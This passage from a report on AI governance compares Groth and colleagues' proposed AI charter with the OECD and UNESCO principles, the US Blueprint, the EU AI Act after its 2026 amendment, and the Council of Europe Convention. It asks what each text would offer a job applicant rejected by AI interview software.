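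The blocs can overlap, though. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement about three weeks later, and its president praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. WAICO is open to any state, and both groups' members also belong to the UN. The two organisations also do different work, so a country can reasonably want to belong to both.

The warning was therefore partly right, but Groth and colleagues were too confident about the remedy. They presented an open congress as the alternative to clubs, yet the clubs grew in the same summer that every UN member state was invited to an open forum. Countries join the clubs for benefits that a forum for debate cannot provide. WAICO offers training and access to technology, and according to the July discussion, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to the most advanced American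 models. A charter that mainly imposed duties on governments would have to compete with these benefits.

### Idealism and the case for existing institutions

Publishers Weekly, reviewing Groth and Nitzberg's book, suggested that the charter might be "overly idealistic" but did not explain why. The obvious reason is that the most powerful states and companies have the least to gain from limiting their own power. Groth and colleagues concede that agreement "will not be easy", and they again respond with the argument from trust.

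The charge of idealism is only partly right. The Geneva meeting showed that bringing governments, companies and civil society together on a global scale is quite practical, and even ICGAI, which Clark called a "virtually all-volunteer" effort, came within six weeks of holding a large international congress. It is more idealistic to expect the participants to move from discussion to accepting duties. None of the three cases got that far with rights for individuals. WAICO's founders did produce a treaty within a year, but they did so by asking members to cooperate on development, which most of them already wanted.

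Others doubt that a new institution is needed. One expert in the July discussion said the UN could most plausibly act like an orchestra's conductor, coordinating the many bodies that already deal with AI without creating new frameworks. ICGAI's proposed network rested on a similar idea. AI affects medicine, policing, employment and trade, and specialised institutions know more about each of these than a new congress would. Coordination is also cheaper and does not require the great powers to agree on a treaty.

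Groth and colleagues would reply that the older institutions are too slow and give too little influence to countries outside the West. Wallach thought the UN was the right place to bring the whole world together, but said that some of its structures had "hamstrung effective governance". He left open whether a new body would have to complement the UN. Magliveras criticizes the UN more harshly and argues that AI needs global regulation because private companies, not states, develop most of it.

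The better choice depends on what the charter is for. A network of existing bodies is probably enough to stop national rules from contradicting one another. But it would not be enough for someone who wants to challenge a decision made by a foreign company's software, unless at least one body in the network had legal authority over that company.

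## How the charter compares with later AI principles, bills of rights and laws

Since 2019 governments have produced five texts that address many of the same issues as the charter. Three are voluntary, one is binding law in the European Union, and one is a treaty that will bind the states that ratify it. All five address parts of the complaint made by D.K., the applicant whom Intuit turned down after a HireVue interview, but in December 2026 none of them would oblige Intuit to answer her.

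### Voluntary principles, 2019 to 2022

The earliest of the five is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has 38 mostly wealthy member countries. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities did the preparatory work in four meetings. The group was close to the mix of people Groth wanted, but only governments could adopt the principles. They did so in May 2019 and revised them in 2024, partly because of generative AI.

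Under the OECD's Principle 1.3, organisations that develop or use AI should explain in plain language, "where feasible and useful", what led to a decision. They should also give people harmed by a decision enough information to challenge it. The United States belongs to the OECD, so D.K. could have quoted this principle to Intuit and HireVue in 2024, but neither company had a legal duty to reply. Principle 1.2 lists autonomy, privacy and non-discrimination among the values to respect, but does not specify who may keep or delete a recording.

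The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is more specific. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted it in November 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The United States was not a member then. It rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

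Under paragraph 38, D.K. could ask why she was rejected and put her case to a named member of staff with the power to correct the decision. Paragraph 73 would let her see and erase her data, with some exceptions. Under paragraph 127, people should be able to refuse to deal with an AI system that imitates a human being and ask for a person instead. But member states apply all of this "on a voluntary basis", so she would need a national law to put it into effect.

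UNESCO also says that governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China is a member state, and some of its cities run scoring schemes like Meritown's. These schemes do not necessarily breach the Recommendation, because a city that adds and deducts points by hand may not be using AI. The Recommendation also gives residents no way to recover points they lose for petitioning the local government.

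The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) fits D.K.'s case best. Officials in the Biden administration wrote it after a year of public consultation. Its five principles address safety, discrimination, data privacy, explanation and human alternatives. It covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. This scope includes both simple statistical formulas and neural networks, which avoids the confusion over how courts' risk scores work.

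Four of the five principles are directly relevant to her interview. Under the one on discrimination, developers should make systems accessible to people with disabilities. "Data Privacy" would give her a say in the use and deletion of the recording. "Notice and Explanation" would entitle her to know how the software contributed to the result. "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback" would let her opt out "where appropriate" and have a person reconsider the decision quickly. These human alternatives should not impose an unreasonable burden on the public, which is close to the protection she needed when she feared that asking for a waiver would count against her.

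Yet the Blueprint opens with a disclaimer that it is non-binding, creates no legal right and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". It also accepts that police may sometimes have good reason not to tell people about a system, an exception that could leave the principle with no effect in cases such as predictive policing. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the Blueprint was only a white paper and had no legal force to revoke. It is now in the Biden White House's online archive.

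### The EU AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted the AI Act in June 2024, on a proposal from the European Commission. It applies directly in all 27 EU countries. It also covers foreign developers that sell systems in the EU, and foreign systems whose results people use there. If D.K. had applied for a job in Berlin, the Act would have applied to the vendor even though it was based in Utah.

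The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which fall in eight fields listed in Annex III, including recruitment. The developer of a recruitment system must examine its data for bias (Article 10) and make human oversight possible (Article 14), and the employer must tell applicants that it is using the system (Article 26). An applicant who is significantly harmed by a decision has the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation from the employer of the software's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86). The applicant can also complain to the national authority that supervises the market (Article 85).

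An applicant in Berlin will have to wait for most of this. The National Law Review (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for high-risk employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so an employer could argue that nobody can invoke it before then either. Even then, under Article 111, software already on the market stays outside these rules until its developer changes the design significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline.

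Other parts of the Act already apply. Cobalt (2026), a law firm, notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 still took effect on 2 August 2026. They mainly cover chatbots and AI-generated content. A company that uses a chatbot to interview people must make sure they know it is a chatbot, but software that scores a recording afterwards probably falls outside the article. A ban on inferring workers' emotions from their faces or voices has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

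For now, the Berlin applicant would get more help from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. It lets her obtain a copy of the recording and the transcript and have errors corrected. Article 22 would also let her demand human intervention and contest the result, but only if the decision was "solely" automated. An employer can often avoid Article 22 by having a manager look at the score. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act covers much of what Article 22 misses because it also applies to decisions in which a person took part.

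The GDPR, a binding law covering hundreds of millions of people, already included rights of access, correction and erasure, and a limited form of recourse, before Groth and colleagues published their first article. This also weakens any claim that the charter would have introduced these rights.

The Omnibus delayed some protections and added others. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, lists ten prohibited practices, up from eight, with the two new bans applying from 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This somewhat eases the conflict between privacy and fair hiring that the charter's first question leaves open.

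The Act does less for an applicant who wants the decision changed. It contains no right to a human interviewer, a second interview, the job or compensation. An authority can fine a company and order it to correct or withdraw its software, but the fine does not go to the applicant. She would have to sue under employment or data protection law, using the explanation as evidence. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such lawsuits easier but abandoned it in 2025.

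The Act also does not require the independent trials that Groth, Nitzberg and Russell wanted. Developers of recruitment software carry out the required assessment themselves, and no outside body checks it before the product goes on sale.

### A treaty with one ratification

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only one of the five that resembles the charter in legal form. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations. Companies and civil society groups attended only as observers, whereas Groth wanted them to participate fully.

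The Convention imposes duties on states. Its chapter on principles covers autonomy (Article 7), transparency (Article 8), non-discrimination (Article 10) and privacy (Article 11). Article 14 requires states to provide effective remedies when AI leads to a violation of human rights, including enough information to contest a decision and a way to complain to an authority. Someone rejected for a job in a ministry would have a fairly good claim to these protections once her country had ratified the Convention.

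Under the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, someone rejected by a private company would have weaker protection than someone rejected by a public authority. Article 3 obliges states to apply the Convention to public authorities, but lets each state choose whether to apply the same rules to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects the treaty's scope with the setting in which states negotiated it. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the Council's parliamentary assembly objected to the unequal treatment before the text was final and asked member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it.

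*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces three declarations, which show that the choices made so far differ. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them. The EU will meet its obligations on companies through the AI Act, so the treaty gives the Berlin applicant little that the Act does not. The Act's delay affects her protection under both.

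D.K. cannot use the treaty yet in any case, because it is not in force. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the next day, the earliest it could have taken effect was 1 February 2027. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, so D.K. could not rely on the treaty at home even after it takes effect.

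### The texts side by side

The references in the table are to the numbered questions, principles, paragraphs or articles of each text.

| Text | Force and reach | Agency | Data control | Transparency | Recourse | Discrimination | Rejected applicant in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth and colleagues' charter | No draft; intended for the whole world | Questions 1 and 2: free choice, possible opt-out | Question 1: privacy, without details | In the article, but not in the questions | In the article, but not in the questions | Question 4: bias in data sets | No clause to use |
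| OECD Principles | Voluntary; 38 members and other adherents | 1.2: autonomy and human oversight | 1.2: privacy in general | 1.3: explanation where feasible | 1.3: information for a challenge | 1.2 and 1.5 | Can ask employer and vendor, as since May 2019; no duty to reply |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Voluntary; 193 states adopted it | 20 and 127: optional use, human instead of AI | 73: access and erasure | 38: notice and reasons | 29 and 38: remedy, human review | 28 and 29 | Can ask employer, as since November 2021; needs a national law to insist |
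| US Blueprint | Voluntary; automated systems affecting the American public | Human alternatives: opt-out where appropriate | Data privacy: consent, deletion | Notice and explanation | Human alternatives: review and remedy | Algorithmic discrimination protections | Could ask employer from October 2022; now only in an archive |
| EU AI Act | Binding; EU market, including foreign firms | 5 and 14: ban on harmful manipulation, human oversight | Mostly left to the GDPR | 26, 50 and 86 | 85: complaint to an authority | 10: checks for bias | Notice and explanation from employer, securely only from 2 December 2027 |
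| Council of Europe Convention | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | 7: individual autonomy | 11: privacy and data protection | 8 and 15 | 14: remedies and complaints | 10 | Nothing yet; claims will depend on national law |

### Common protections and rare ones

All five texts address discrimination, transparency, privacy and some form of recourse, though the EU relies mainly on its older data protection law for privacy. The official texts offered the rejected applicant better transparency and recourse than Groth's numbered questions would have.

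Shared sources are a better explanation for the overlap than influence by Groth. Both the OECD and UNESCO cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and data protection law had included rights of access and correction for decades. Representatives of the OECD attended the Berkeley workshop that Groth and colleagues mention, but its subject was the future of work, and the OECD's account of how it drafted its Principles does not mention a charter.

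Limits on use have also become more concrete since 2018, when they were the vaguest item on Groth's list. Article 5 of the AI Act bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to penalties in an unrelated part of life. The ban has applied to companies as well as public authorities since February 2025. It would probably make a system like Meritown's illegal in the EU, even if residents could appeal their scores.

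A right to opt out of automated systems remains rare. The Blueprint makes it a principle, and UNESCO supports the optional use of AI and respects people's wish "not to take part in all technological developments". Neither the AI Act nor the Convention contains a general right to refuse an automated system. One practical reason is that an employer that lets anyone request a human interviewer has to keep enough interviewers to meet the demand, and a right that companies must pay for meets more resistance than a duty to publish information. None of the five documents gives a firm the right to stay out of automation.

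Protection from narrowed choice is rarer still, although Nitzberg and colleagues described that harm more carefully than any other. UNESCO comes closest, asking in paragraph 113 for users to have access to diverse viewpoints and in paragraph 51 for research into how AI recommendations affect people's autonomy in making decisions. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A shopper who stops receiving a clothing chain's coupons has not suffered that kind of harm, and she can lose them without anyone deceiving her.

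Another European law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, provides a partial remedy. Article 38 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. This amounts to a right to switch off personalisation on those services, but users must know about the option to use it, and it does not show them what the personalised version left out.

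The texts differ most clearly on retraining. Under OECD Principle 2.4, governments should support workers through training and social protection, and UNESCO's paragraph 118 adds that such programmes should have enough public money. The Blueprint's five principles omit retraining, as do the AI Act and the Convention, apart from the latter two's provisions on understanding and using AI. Groth and colleagues asked how to build retraining into automation itself, which suggests that the companies that automate would share the burden, whereas the OECD and UNESCO texts leave most of it with governments.

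### Binding texts have narrower reach

The voluntary texts cover far more people and uses than the binding ones. UNESCO's applies to AI in every sector and at every stage of a system's life, and the OECD's Principles are almost as broad. The AI Act reserves its strictest rules for listed uses, which do not include several of Groth's opening examples. Annex III does not class personalised prices in a shop or game as high-risk, or software that sets car insurance premiums, although it does list life and health insurance. The Convention applies to AI more generally, but it excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

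The AI Act can apply to an American vendor whose software scores people in Berlin, so its reach is wider than that of the Blueprint, which concerns the American public. This partly answers the question about cross-border disputes that Groth's articles leave open, but the Act does not protect someone in Nairobi whom the same vendor's software rejects for a job there.

States have an obvious reason to accept broader language when no court will enforce it. The Convention's wider membership, however, made its provisions less specific. In an opinion on the draft, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe found that it often contained "very general and abstract provisions", because negotiators had to accommodate different legal and political traditions. Groth and his colleagues wanted a still wider range of countries, including China and Russia, and would have faced a more severe version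 of the same problem.

The strongest argument for voluntary texts is that legislators borrow from them. The drafters of the Convention took their definition of an AI system from the version the OECD adopted in November 2023, and the AI Act's definition closely resembles it. A common definition makes it easier for a company to work out which rules apply in different countries. The OECD's wording became part of binding law within a year, but the softer promises on retraining did not.
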